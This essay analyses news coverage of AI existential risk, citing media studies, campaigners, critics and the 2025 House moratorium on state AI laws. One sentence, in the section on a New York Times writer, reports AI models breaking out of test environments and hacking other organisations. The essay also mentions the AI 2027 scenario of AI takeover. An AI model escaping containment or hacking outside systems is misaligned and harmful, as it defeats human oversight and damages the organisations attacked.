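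The share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent), and higher in Europe (9.0 percent) than in North America (6.7 percent). The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had located, mainly because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer available, so the sample is weak evidence about subscription newspapers.

These figures bear on the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Privacy came up in 13.6 percent of the articles and discrimination in 13.0 percent, each nearly twice as often as existential risk. Economic harms came up in 25.3 percent, more than three times as often as existential risk. Environmental harm was the exception, coming up about a quarter as often. The figures don't show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction, but they are hard to reconcile with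 the idea that the press was preoccupied with it.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of the same period by the same researchers, shows how much the choice of categories matters. It covers 12,385 articles reporting harms in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The catalogue puts extinction in the same category as chatbot mistakes, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

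That category accounted for 20.0 percent of the American articles, three times the North American figure for existential risk in the larger study. In left-leaning American outlets, it consisted largely of articles about systems that did not work reliably, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI wiping out humankind. The 20.0 percent figure is therefore not evidence that a fifth of reporting on AI's harms concerns loss of control.

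### A small share and a growing amount

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.2 percent of the 16,312 that reported a harm and 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles on AI. Whether this amounts to neglect depends partly on which total is used. Even the larger total includes articles that would not be expected to discuss extinction, such as headset reviews, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "self-driving car".

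A share also conceals the amount of coverage, meaning the number of articles. Ryazanov and Öhman's data show how far the two can diverge. The sites they studied published an average of 132 AI articles a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month after it. Multiplying by the shares with danger-related language gives:

- before the release, 132 × 0.377, or about 50 such articles a month;
- after the release, 842 × 0.448, or about 377 a month.

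The share of AI articles that contained danger language grew by about a fifth, while the number of such articles grew more than sevenfold. Articles without danger language also increased, from about 82 a month to 465. A campaigner's complaint that most AI articles still didn't mention danger could therefore be true at the same time as an AI executive's complaint that there were far more alarming stories.

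The growth in the amount of coverage may be exaggerated because the researchers found articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in their collection came from the first six months. This problem affects the share of alarming articles less, as long as Google did not miss old alarming articles more often than old reassuring ones.

For their 27-country project, Allaham and Kieslich located 163,314 articles from 277 outlets over 34 months, or about 17 a month per outlet, including articles later lost to paywalls and dead links. If 2.8 percent of them mentioned existential risk, the average outlet mentioned it about once every two months. At that rate, someone who read every AI article on one news site would have come across the subject roughly several times a year, often perhaps in passing. The estimate is rough because the lost articles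 may have differed from the rest, some outlets published far more than others, and the average combines the quiet months of 2022 with the spring of 2023.

Agenda-setting research compares an issue's coverage with that of other issues, so it would need a subject's share of all news, which none of these studies measures. A subject that takes up 3 percent of AI coverage takes up a far smaller share of all news, which also includes wars, elections and food prices.

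Counting articles also can't show how much of the coverage should be about existential risk. Allaham and colleagues describe it as a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage and seem more troubled by how little they found on the environment. Someone who takes the danger as seriously as the median AI researcher does might reasonably think 2.8 percent of AI articles is far too few, but it might seem plenty to someone who considers the idea science fiction.

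### Hype, caution or drama

The studies seem to contradict one another about AI journalism overall. Nielsen concludes that reporters tend to follow industry and often accept its claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Vicsek and Feher's team found that coverage in elite American newspapers was cautious and expressed disappointment more often than excitement. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who saw more drama than hype or caution.

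Part of the disagreement is about the word "hype". Vicsek's study counted an article as hype rhetoric only if it contained grand expectations, such as a comparison between AI and the discovery of fire. Nielsen's complaint also covers reporters who repeat a company's claims without checking them. A reporter who copies a modest claim from a press release would therefore contribute to hype only in Nielsen's sense.

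The choice of newspapers matters at least as much. Benefits outweighed costs in 58 percent of *The Wall Street Journal*'s articles but in only 29 percent of *The Washington Post*'s. Without the *Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the sample, the overall result changes from mildly favourable to mildly unfavourable, with costs outweighing benefits in 46 percent of the remaining 108 articles and benefits outweighing costs in 34 percent.

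Timing explains some of the remaining difference, because most of the research behind Nielsen's verdict predates ChatGPT. Magalhães and Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the open letters and the first headlines about extinction. They found that reporters treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its outcome as uncertain and contested by governments, companies, experts and citizens. They call this a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists are among the actors. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons.

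The recurring theme that Magalhães and Smit identified is compatible with a share of 2.8 percent, because a theme can recur in every newspaper while appearing in few articles. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" in which journalists give prominence to claims about extinction at the expense of current problems. A few front pages could also create that impression without changing the average share much. The large automated studies did not record prominence, so they cannot be used to test her claim.

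The coding schemes differ so much that the same article would produce quite different results under each. The table shows the likely results for a hypothetical newspaper report that covers the extinction statement of May 2023 and quotes the head of an AI company.

| Study | Articles and period | Likely coding of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399, 2009–2018 | Main topic "threats"; company source |
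| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098, 2010–2021 | Perhaps "AI and governance"; none of the four risks |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208, 2021–2022 | Costs outweigh benefits; company source |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846, 2022–2023 | Danger-related, like a story about email fraud |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312, 2022–2024 | Existential risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385, 2022–2024 | System safety, like a story about an unreliable chatbot |

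Only the 27-country study would yield a published percentage for extinction. The others are evidence about the surroundings in which such a report appeared.

### Who gets quoted

The finding that company sources predominate is the best supported in this research, because different teams reached it in different countries with different methods. In Vicsek's sample, people working for companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, independent experts in 134 and politicians or officials in 35. Nielsen cites a Canadian report that found "very few critical voices" in Canada's established media.

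Tone varied with the choice of sources. Vicsek's team examined whether articles quoted people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had built it. When these were the only sources, 71 percent of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent when no such people were quoted. This does not prove that the sources produced the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call other people first.

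In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) looked at 30 years of American and British coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars, according to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues. When one of the most famous researchers starts to warn of extinction, as Hinton did in 2023, this concentration helps the warning spread, an advantage that less famous researchers and volunteers from protest groups don't have.

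None of these studies counts how often newspapers covered or quoted AI safety campaign groups. The closest figure is Vicsek's count of activists, who appeared in 8 of the 208 articles, or 4 percent. Seven of those eight articles focused mainly on AI's downsides, a higher proportion than for any other kind of source. But "activist" could also mean someone campaigning against facial recognition, so at most eight articles included activists worried about extinction.

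The sample also ends in June 2022, almost a year before Meindertsma founded PauseAI and before MIRI turned to the general public, so it can't show whether newspapers neglected their campaigns. Studies covering the years when the groups did seek attention record what articles were about, but not whether a campaigner appeared in them. The latest article in any of the samples dates from October 2024.

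Searching an archive for the groups' names would be a start, but it could undercount or overcount coverage of their arguments. Newspapers might report an open letter at length and name its famous signatories but not the organisation that wrote it. They might also name a group when describing a protest outside an office but not say why its members were there. Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance" to the way companies develop and introduce AI. Measuring how much space these people got would require coding who was speaking, what they wanted and whether the article explained their reasons.

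## 2024 to mid-2026: why campaigners struggled to get covered

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many reporters guessed that something in the laboratory had frightened the board, but the board never said so, and most coverage was about who controlled a very valuable company.

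The next big story about catastrophic risk was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and comparable disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The tone of the international summits changed too. Britain had called its summit the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By then reporters were busy with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American investors in January. They soon also had warnings about office jobs and local disputes over data centres to cover.

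The counts of newspaper articles stop in October 2024, so it is uncertain how far coverage of extinction fell. But people who disagree about the danger noticed the same change. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the press had been far too alarmist, wrote in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the mood had shifted from AI as a threat to AI as an opportunity. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode sympathetic to the warnings, starts from the same observation. In April 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

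There are at least seven explanations for the campaigners' difficulty. They overlap, and some of them blame the campaigners.

### Waiting for something to happen

Journalists mostly report things that have happened. A forecast of extinction is not tied to an event that gives editors a particular day to report it, and an editor who has run the story once has little reason to run it again. Damage to the ozone layer received little coverage when it was only a theoretical prediction, and a great deal after satellite pictures showed it.

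If a lack of events was the obstacle, coverage should have clustered around events and thinned out between them, as it roughly did in 2023, when two open letters, a resignation and a summit each produced a burst of stories. Campaigners later tried to create their own news events. In April 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems become all-powerful within a few years and then wipe out humanity. The Future of Life Institute gave none of the leading companies better than a D for their plans to prevent existential threats. Both appear in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), a feature in *The Atlantic*, so the tactic won coverage at least once.

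AI companies had a steadier supply of news events than campaigners, because every new model comes with a release date and an announcement. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* says readers who open three news websites after a big release can expect much the same story on each.

But newspapers print plenty of forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. News organisations around the world reported it, although the only event was the prediction itself. It helped that Amodei ran an AI company, because reporters already relied heavily on company sources. The need for events helps explain when extinction got into the news, but not why a forecast of unemployment could be reported without one.

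### Following the politicians

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the views in their stories to the range of views that officials express. If senior politicians disagree about a war, newspapers report both positions and quote outsiders who hold either one. If the politicians agree, outsiders who oppose their position mostly go unquoted, even if much of the public shares their opinion. Only officials with some power over the outcome count, so one dissenting senator does little to widen the range.

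This can happen without censorship or cowardice, because reporters may sincerely believe that elected officials represent the public and that starting an argument is not a journalist's job. NBC questioned the conduct of El Salvador's leaders while Congress was arguing about human rights there, but virtually dropped the subject after a 1984 election produced a president whom both American parties could accept. Bennett recalls challenging Tom Brokaw, the presenter of NBC's evening news, about this. Brokaw asked what else journalists could have done once Congress had gone quiet.

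AI fits this pattern fairly well. The subject was prominent in 2023, when Downing Street and the White House took it up. SB 1047 then divided California's Democrats. The legislature supported it, while Newsom and the former Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, so reporters could cover the dispute by quoting politicians. After the Paris summit, the leaders of the main Western governments mostly discussed how to build AI faster. Bennett also expected news coverage to include a wider range of voices on "pocketbook" subjects, which may have helped people who objected to data centres because of their electricity bills.

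Politicians who disagree with their colleagues also tend to produce votes, hearings and vetoes. Coverage would therefore often look the same whether reporters follow officials or events, and the case of SB 1047 can't show which they do. Newspapers could also have influenced politicians, who may have stopped talking about extinction partly because newspapers had.

Later research found indexing to be looser than Bennett's summary suggests. In *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, Scott Althaus and colleagues studied coverage of a crisis between the United States and Libya. Journalists seemed to look abroad for opinions that contradicted American policy, and they gave some members of the American elite more weight than others. Silence in Washington made a story about loss of control less likely, but a reporter who wanted official backing for one could also have looked abroad. In January 2025,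 for example, an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio published a report, supported by 30 countries, on the risks of advanced AI.

### Boredom, cost and familiarity

The economist Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, thought that the public loses interest in almost any problem whether or not anyone has solved it. Salon's *On Haiti, America's short attention span strikes again* (2010) quotes his opening lines, in which a problem "suddenly leaps into prominence" and then fades while "still largely unresolved". His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

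1. Experts and advocates recognise a problem that the public has not noticed.
2. A crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters what Downs, in a phrase quoted by the political scientist Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

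AI fits this list easily, but so would nearly any subject that newspapers once covered heavily and now cover less, because the stages have no fixed length. For AI, the years before 2023 were the first stage, and ChatGPT and the open letters began the second. The third came when opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive developers out of California, and when Vance and others described caution as a way of losing to China.

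Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs had relied on his own impressions rather than on measurements. They looked for his cycle in the structure of the American government. They used official manuals to collect 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in defence, welfare, education and two other areas it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Agencies that governments set up in response to public concern remain after the concern fades.

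Something similar happened with AI. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Peters and Hogwood would probably call the American change a "succession", in which a new body replaces an old one and works on similar problems. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names and kept testing models. Their survival is poor evidence about news coverage, though, since an agency can work for years without reporters taking an interest.

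Critics of the extinction warnings describe a different cycle, in which interest fades because the fear was mistaken. A January 2024 article reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024) applies this "tech panic cycle" to generative AI. It argues that as people get used to a new tool, they find that the alarmists exaggerated, and the media gradually move on without correcting the record. The Centre's podcast episode also mentions that people had become familiar with AI, using it for work and school and to plan their children's birthday parties.

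A fall in coverage is consistent with both cycles, so it cannot show whether the warnings were wrong. After the fall, Downs's cycle allows for sudden revivals of interest in an unsolved problem, whereas the panic cycle ends with a few alarmists whom hardly anyone listens to. Familiarity with chatbots is also weak evidence about whether the warnings were right. Someone who has planned a party with a chatbot has learned something about that chatbot, but very little about whether people could control a much more capable system.

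### A story that a reporter did not write

In August 2026 a writer for *The New York Times* explained, as journalists seldom do, why they had not covered a subject earlier. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In May the writer had met Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who was giving a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Soares said he was baffled that more journalists weren't covering the danger. The conversation stayed with the writer, but mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing, and an article about extinction seemed "at best, premature, and, at worst, like scaremongering".

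The last phrase describes a professional risk. People who run an alarming story look foolish if it comes to nothing, but editors are rarely blamed for leaving a story out. Cautious editors would therefore probably prefer profiles, opinion columns and book reviews, which attribute the fear to somebody else. The feature in *The Atlantic*, for example, gave Soares and other "doomers" plenty of room while warning that apocalyptic predictions about AI "can scan as outlandish". *The New York Times* itself had profiled Yudkowsky in September 2025. But nobody seems to have checked whether extinction appeared more often in such formats than in ordinary news reports.

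Reporters also had reason to fear that AI companies were using them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction helped AI companies avoid regulation. It cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to AlgorithmWatch, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the technology writer Bode complained in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* that stories about AI escaping human control lazily repeat what chief executives say and hide human failures. A journalist who expected this reaction from colleagues might well choose another topic.

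Yet these fears should have been just as strong in June 2023, when *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Perhaps the famous signatories of 2023 had made the subject respectable for a while, and by 2026 their warnings were no longer news. Avoiding the subject also goes against commercial interest. According to Freethink, a *Guardian* writer reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. These are anecdotes about successful articles, and nobody keeps track of the unsuccessful ones. Still, they make it unlikely that editors avoided the subject because readers found it dull.

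The writer's other reason was that nearer harms seemed more important. They are also easier to report, because a journalist can interview people who live near a proposed data centre, attend the planning meeting, or talk to someone who has been made redundant. Economic harms were already well ahead of existential risk in the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues.

Competition for space is a less convincing explanation for the press as a whole. The number of articles about AI had multiplied since 2022, so newspapers could have increased their coverage of extinction as well as of jobs and data centres. Mass unemployment, like extinction, was still only a forecast in May 2026, but the writer found it easier to take seriously. This suggests that the fear of scaremongering mattered more than the writer acknowledged.

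This is one person's recollection, written after a series of incidents had made Soares look prescient. It is somewhat credible because it doesn't flatter the writer. It also supports the idea that coverage depends on events, since the same argument from Soares led to no article in May but a long one in August, after AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organisations.

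### Too many caveats

Some supporters of the cause think advocates lost coverage because of how they communicated. Researchers are trained to state probabilities and list exceptions, most of which are lost when their work is cut to a headline. One sympathiser counted nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words, one of which strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The same person thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been a great opportunity because its title frightened people, and that other advocates had wasted it by saying in public that things were more complicated.

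The habit developed over a decade in which, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Long reports full of caveats suit that audience. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the advocates, also accuses them of replacing "human extinction" with "national security" and "catastrophic dual-use" (dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses) when they noticed the mood had changed. Either phrase may get advocates a hearing in government, but it is less alarming to newspaper readers.

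Caveats were probably not the main obstacle to coverage, because blunt campaigners did not consistently do much better than careful ones. Bluntness worked for Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the 22-word statement of 2023. But Soares, who is very blunt, was still wondering in May 2026 why so few journalists wrote about the danger. Caveats do not reliably prevent alarming coverage either. The open letter of 2015 was mild, but it still led to alarming headlines.

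Short messages are also easy to dispute. In the documentary *The AI Doc*, released in March 2026, the campaigner Connor Leahy says that there is "more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on developing AI. Other advocates and Senator Bernie Sanders have repeated the line. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, calls it false, because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, competition and much else already apply to AI. Leahy could reply that none of these laws was written to prevent loss of control, but that takes longer to explain than the slogan. Advocates who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten also cannot honestly use a message as simple as "everyone will die".

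### Marches, hunger strikes and a police search

A campaign without famous members can try to make news by protesting. In *Images of Protest* (1996), the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, DC, in 1982 and 1991 with reports in two newspapers and on three television networks. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and whether the media were already covering its subject.

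AI protests were small and often poorly timed for news coverage. In June 2025, a few dozen PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. *Business Insider* covered it, but national newspapers would seldom cover a protest that small, whatever it was about.

Small groups can make up for their lack of numbers with dramatic protests. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another outside DeepMind in London. In a statement titled *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the company's management and employees to do all they could to stop the race towards more powerful AI. He also asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to halt the development of frontier models if every other major company agreed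 to do the same.

*Business Insider* soon published two articles. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi had ended his strike after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. Its reporter also listened to a video call in which Reichstadter and Sheremet discussed how to get the attention of AI executives and tried to console each other. The three strikers probably received more publicity per person than any march had. But fainting and doctors' advice are more newsworthy than a conditional promise by Hassabis, and a story about the strikers may not leave room for their reasons.

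Bennett had also written that when people outside the official range of debate do get into the news, it is usually through civil disobedience, protest or law-breaking, which puts them in a negative light. Stop AI, a tiny group in the San Francisco Bay Area that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, is an extreme example. One of its founders had said in a podcast in October 2024, "What I want to do is get on the news." The group invited reporters to the steps of a San Francisco courthouse at eight in the morning on 21 November 2025 to hear its members and some AI experts speak before a trial.

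The founder was missing that same day. Stop AI had expelled him after he allegedly assaulted another member, and had told the police it feared for AI developers' safety. *Wired* reported OpenAI's lockdown of its San Francisco offices, and *The San Francisco Standard* was following the police search in December. Weiss-Blatt later came across the courthouse invitation while looking for unreported details.

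The reporters' choices are hard to fault. A man who might be armed and looking for AI developers is news, while a march of a few dozen people is little evidence of what the public thinks. Selective reporting helps to explain why protesters' arguments rarely reached the public, but the protests might have stayed small even with more coverage.

### The opposite complaint

Unlike the campaigners, Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists gave the extinction warnings far too much publicity and the people behind them far too little scrutiny. She is a communication researcher who wrote a book about the press's turn against large technology companies, and she publishes a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

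She argues that news organisations had an incentive to frighten people, as the readership of the *Guardian* and *Financial Times* articles suggests, and that science fiction had prepared audiences to be frightened. This produced a false choice between salvation and doom, which crowded out everything in between. She cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent concerned positive uses of AI. The exaggeration matters, she writes, because bans on open models, surveillance of computers and even air strikes on data centres could begin to look reasonable if the survival of the species seems to be at stake.

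Weiss-Blatt also criticises reporters for quoting the warnings without describing the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which overlap. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning, and many of their leading figures regard AI as an existential threat. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and some of them concluded that even a small chance of extinction deserves a great deal of both. Three rich men, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for much of the work, and Weiss-Blatt holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds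 that person's work.

*The AI Doc* annoyed her for similar reasons. She wrote that it "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". The film set Yudkowsky beside Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, as though their expertise were equal. Viewers did not learn that Leahy had called for a 20-year pause, or that the Future of Life Institute had given $500,000 to the organisation of Tristan Harris, whom the film presents as a moderate between two extremes.

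The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* agrees with Weiss-Blatt that news coverage often fuels panic about AI, and adds that existential risk gets most of the attention. If that means most articles, it is wrong, as the 27-country count showed. Nielsen did think early British headlines about generative AI were perhaps closer to Weiss-Blatt's account than older coverage had been. Her 13 percent figure covers only positive headlines, and the other 87 percent were not necessarily about doom, since they would also have included headlines about students cheating or a new product's faults.

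She may still be right about prominence, which the big counts did not measure, and about 2023, when most of her examples appeared. In her newsletter, she also reviewed ten studies of AI coverage and, according to the summary in Reletter's *AI Panic*, criticised them for overlooking organised online creators and influencers. Counts of newspaper articles would not include those creators' videos.

The case for more scrutiny of the movements is stronger than the case that extinction dominated the news, because readers should know who pays for a campaign. But the same three questions apply to executives who say that AI is safe or that regulation would be ruinous, and Weiss-Blatt is less interested in asking them about executives. Her reason is that optimists build things while doomers try to stop them, which assumes that the things are worth building. Knowing the source of an argument also doesn't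 show that the argument is bad. Hinton and Bengio had made their careers in academic computer science, outside both movements.

She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, a reporter who investigated the movements properly would also end up writing about the companies.

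Some journalists did investigate. In October 2023, *Politico* described how a network funded by Moskovitz paid for AI advisers in congressional offices. *The Washington Post* reported on effective altruist university groups that were drawing students into AI safety. A summary on the movement's forum, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, described the article as positive about the students but noted that it quoted critics who compared the movement to a religion.

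## 2025: the ban on state AI laws that lawmakers missed in a budget bill

Campaigners often failed to get coverage because there was no event for reporters to write about. Reporters had one in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which became known as the moratorium. Newspapers already wrote about the AI industry every day, yet at least one member who voted for the bill did not know the moratorium was in it.

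### From a late-night draft to a 99–1 vote

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the clause late on 11 May 2025. It was part of what they called the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax cuts, extra money for defence and immigration enforcement, and cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The clause was about 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term that could include software for choosing employees or tenants. It exempted laws that made AI easier to buy or use.

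The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote, almost entirely along party lines. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on X that she "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". She called the clause a violation of states' rights and promised to oppose the bill if the Senate sent it back with the clause still in it.

Two days later the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, proposed a version under which states could keep regulating AI, but those that did would lose money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, let this version stay in the bill. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, protested against the ruling on 22 June. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the longer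 one, but she abandoned the deal a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

Cruz had been the clause's most prominent supporter in the Senate, but he voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on AI governance in companies, therefore reads too much into the 99–1 vote by treating it as a sign that Congress is not prepared to end the states' authority over AI.

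California's law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the law to 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The House version of the ban would have prevented states from enforcing any of these laws until 2035.

### Riders, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

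The moratorium was a rider, meaning a provision in a larger bill on another subject. A rider passes or fails with the bill, so members who wanted the tax cuts but disliked the moratorium had to cast a single vote on both. Riders can also add rules for AI companies, as supporters of the British "kill switch" amendment intended in 2026.

The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) explains that the parties agree on few bills, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures that would probably fail on their own to the few that must pass. Members had introduced scores of bills on AI, for example, and hardly any had made progress.

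The budget bill was especially attractive because it could pass through a procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate in practice, because a minority can filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely. Senate rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority is enough. Republicans had 53 seats and could pass one without Democratic votes.

The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is meant to prevent a majority from passing its whole programme this way. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous" to the budget. A provision is extraneous if, for example, it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is merely incidental to some other aim. The parliamentarian advises on whether a provision is extraneous, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that is.

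A plain ban on state laws is hard to describe as a budget measure. "That sounds to me like a policy change," said John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, who thought the ban was unlikely to survive. The Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal money, which is presumably why the parliamentarian accepted it.

The Byrd rule applies only in the Senate, but it may have affected coverage in the House. Brown and O'Brien (2025) described the clause for the Associated Press (AP) in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, but added that it faced long odds in the Senate. An editor with space for one more story about the bill could reasonably have preferred a provision that seemed likely to become law. The forecast was wrong about the parliamentarian's ruling, but nobody knew that until a month after the House had voted.

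### A thousand pages, one night and one vote

The bill was 1,037 pages long when it reached the House floor. Leaders finished the final version at 10:40 p.m., which, according to The New York Times, gave members eight hours to read it and decide how to vote. "You know, it's hard to read over 1,000 pages when things keep changing," Greene said.

This excuse is weaker than it sounds. The moratorium had been public for eleven days when the House voted, and Democrats objected to it repeatedly during the debate. One of them, Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania, later pointed out that he had raised it. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, made the same excuse about a clause limiting judges' power to punish people who disobey court orders. A committee had approved that clause three weeks before the vote. Members of Congress seldom read bills this long in full. They rely on party leaders and staff to tell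 them what matters, and in May 2025 the leaders were occupied with the tax, spending and climate measures that would decide the last few votes.

Reporters had much the same priorities. The House voted once on the whole bill, so no roll call showed who supported the moratorium, and reporters had no close result or surprising defector to write about from a separate vote on it. The suspense was over whether the bill would pass at all. The Medicaid cuts also threatened millions of people's health insurance, while a ban on enforcing AI laws would have had few victims a reporter could interview that week.

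Democrats' objections did little to change this, since the party objected to nearly everything in the bill. But Greene was a Republican and Trump supporter who had voted for the bill. Once Republicans disagreed in public, reporters could write about the moratorium as a dispute within the governing party, which fits Bennett's idea that journalists take their range of opinion from officials. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, welcomed Greene's change of mind and told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that he hoped to kill the clause in the Senate.

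### Who reported the clause, and when

The first report seems to have been *Republicans Try to Cram Ban on AI Regulation Into Budget Reconciliation Bill*, which the technology site 404 Media published on 12 May, the morning after the committee released the text. It predicted that the Medicaid cuts would get most of the attention. Other technology writers followed within days. Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism's *New Law Would Ban All AI Regulation for a Decade* that the clause would stop federal regulation as well, although the passage the article quoted applied only to states and local governments.

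The mainstream media reported the moratorium before the House passed it. The AP article came out on 16 May, six days before the vote, and the business magazine *Fortune* and other outlets ran it. The Californian news organisation CalMatters published a story about California's own laws the same day. Dozens of state attorneys general from both parties had just written to Congress to oppose the clause.

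More general coverage followed Greene's post. NOTUS reported on the post on 3 June, the day *The Washington Post* covered a letter against the clause from 260 state lawmakers. *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* (Rascius, 2025) covered the clause for the McClatchy newspapers on 4 June. A *New York Times* article on 6 June was mainly about Republicans who regretted their votes, and the moratorium was one of its two main examples. Greene had made the clause newsworthy largely as a story about careless lawmaking.

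These dates show the order in which some outlets first covered the subject, but not how much they published or how prominently. Nobody appears to have counted the articles, and no pollster seems to have asked whether people had heard of the clause. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank that commissioned polls on the moratorium, wrote that Americans had been unaware of it when the House voted, but gave no figures. The common description of the clause as "little noticed" therefore rests on what lawmakers said afterwards and on the dates of articles. The *Times* judged that the clause was among several provisions that got little notice or debate on the House floor, though the same article described Democrats repeatedly objecting to it.

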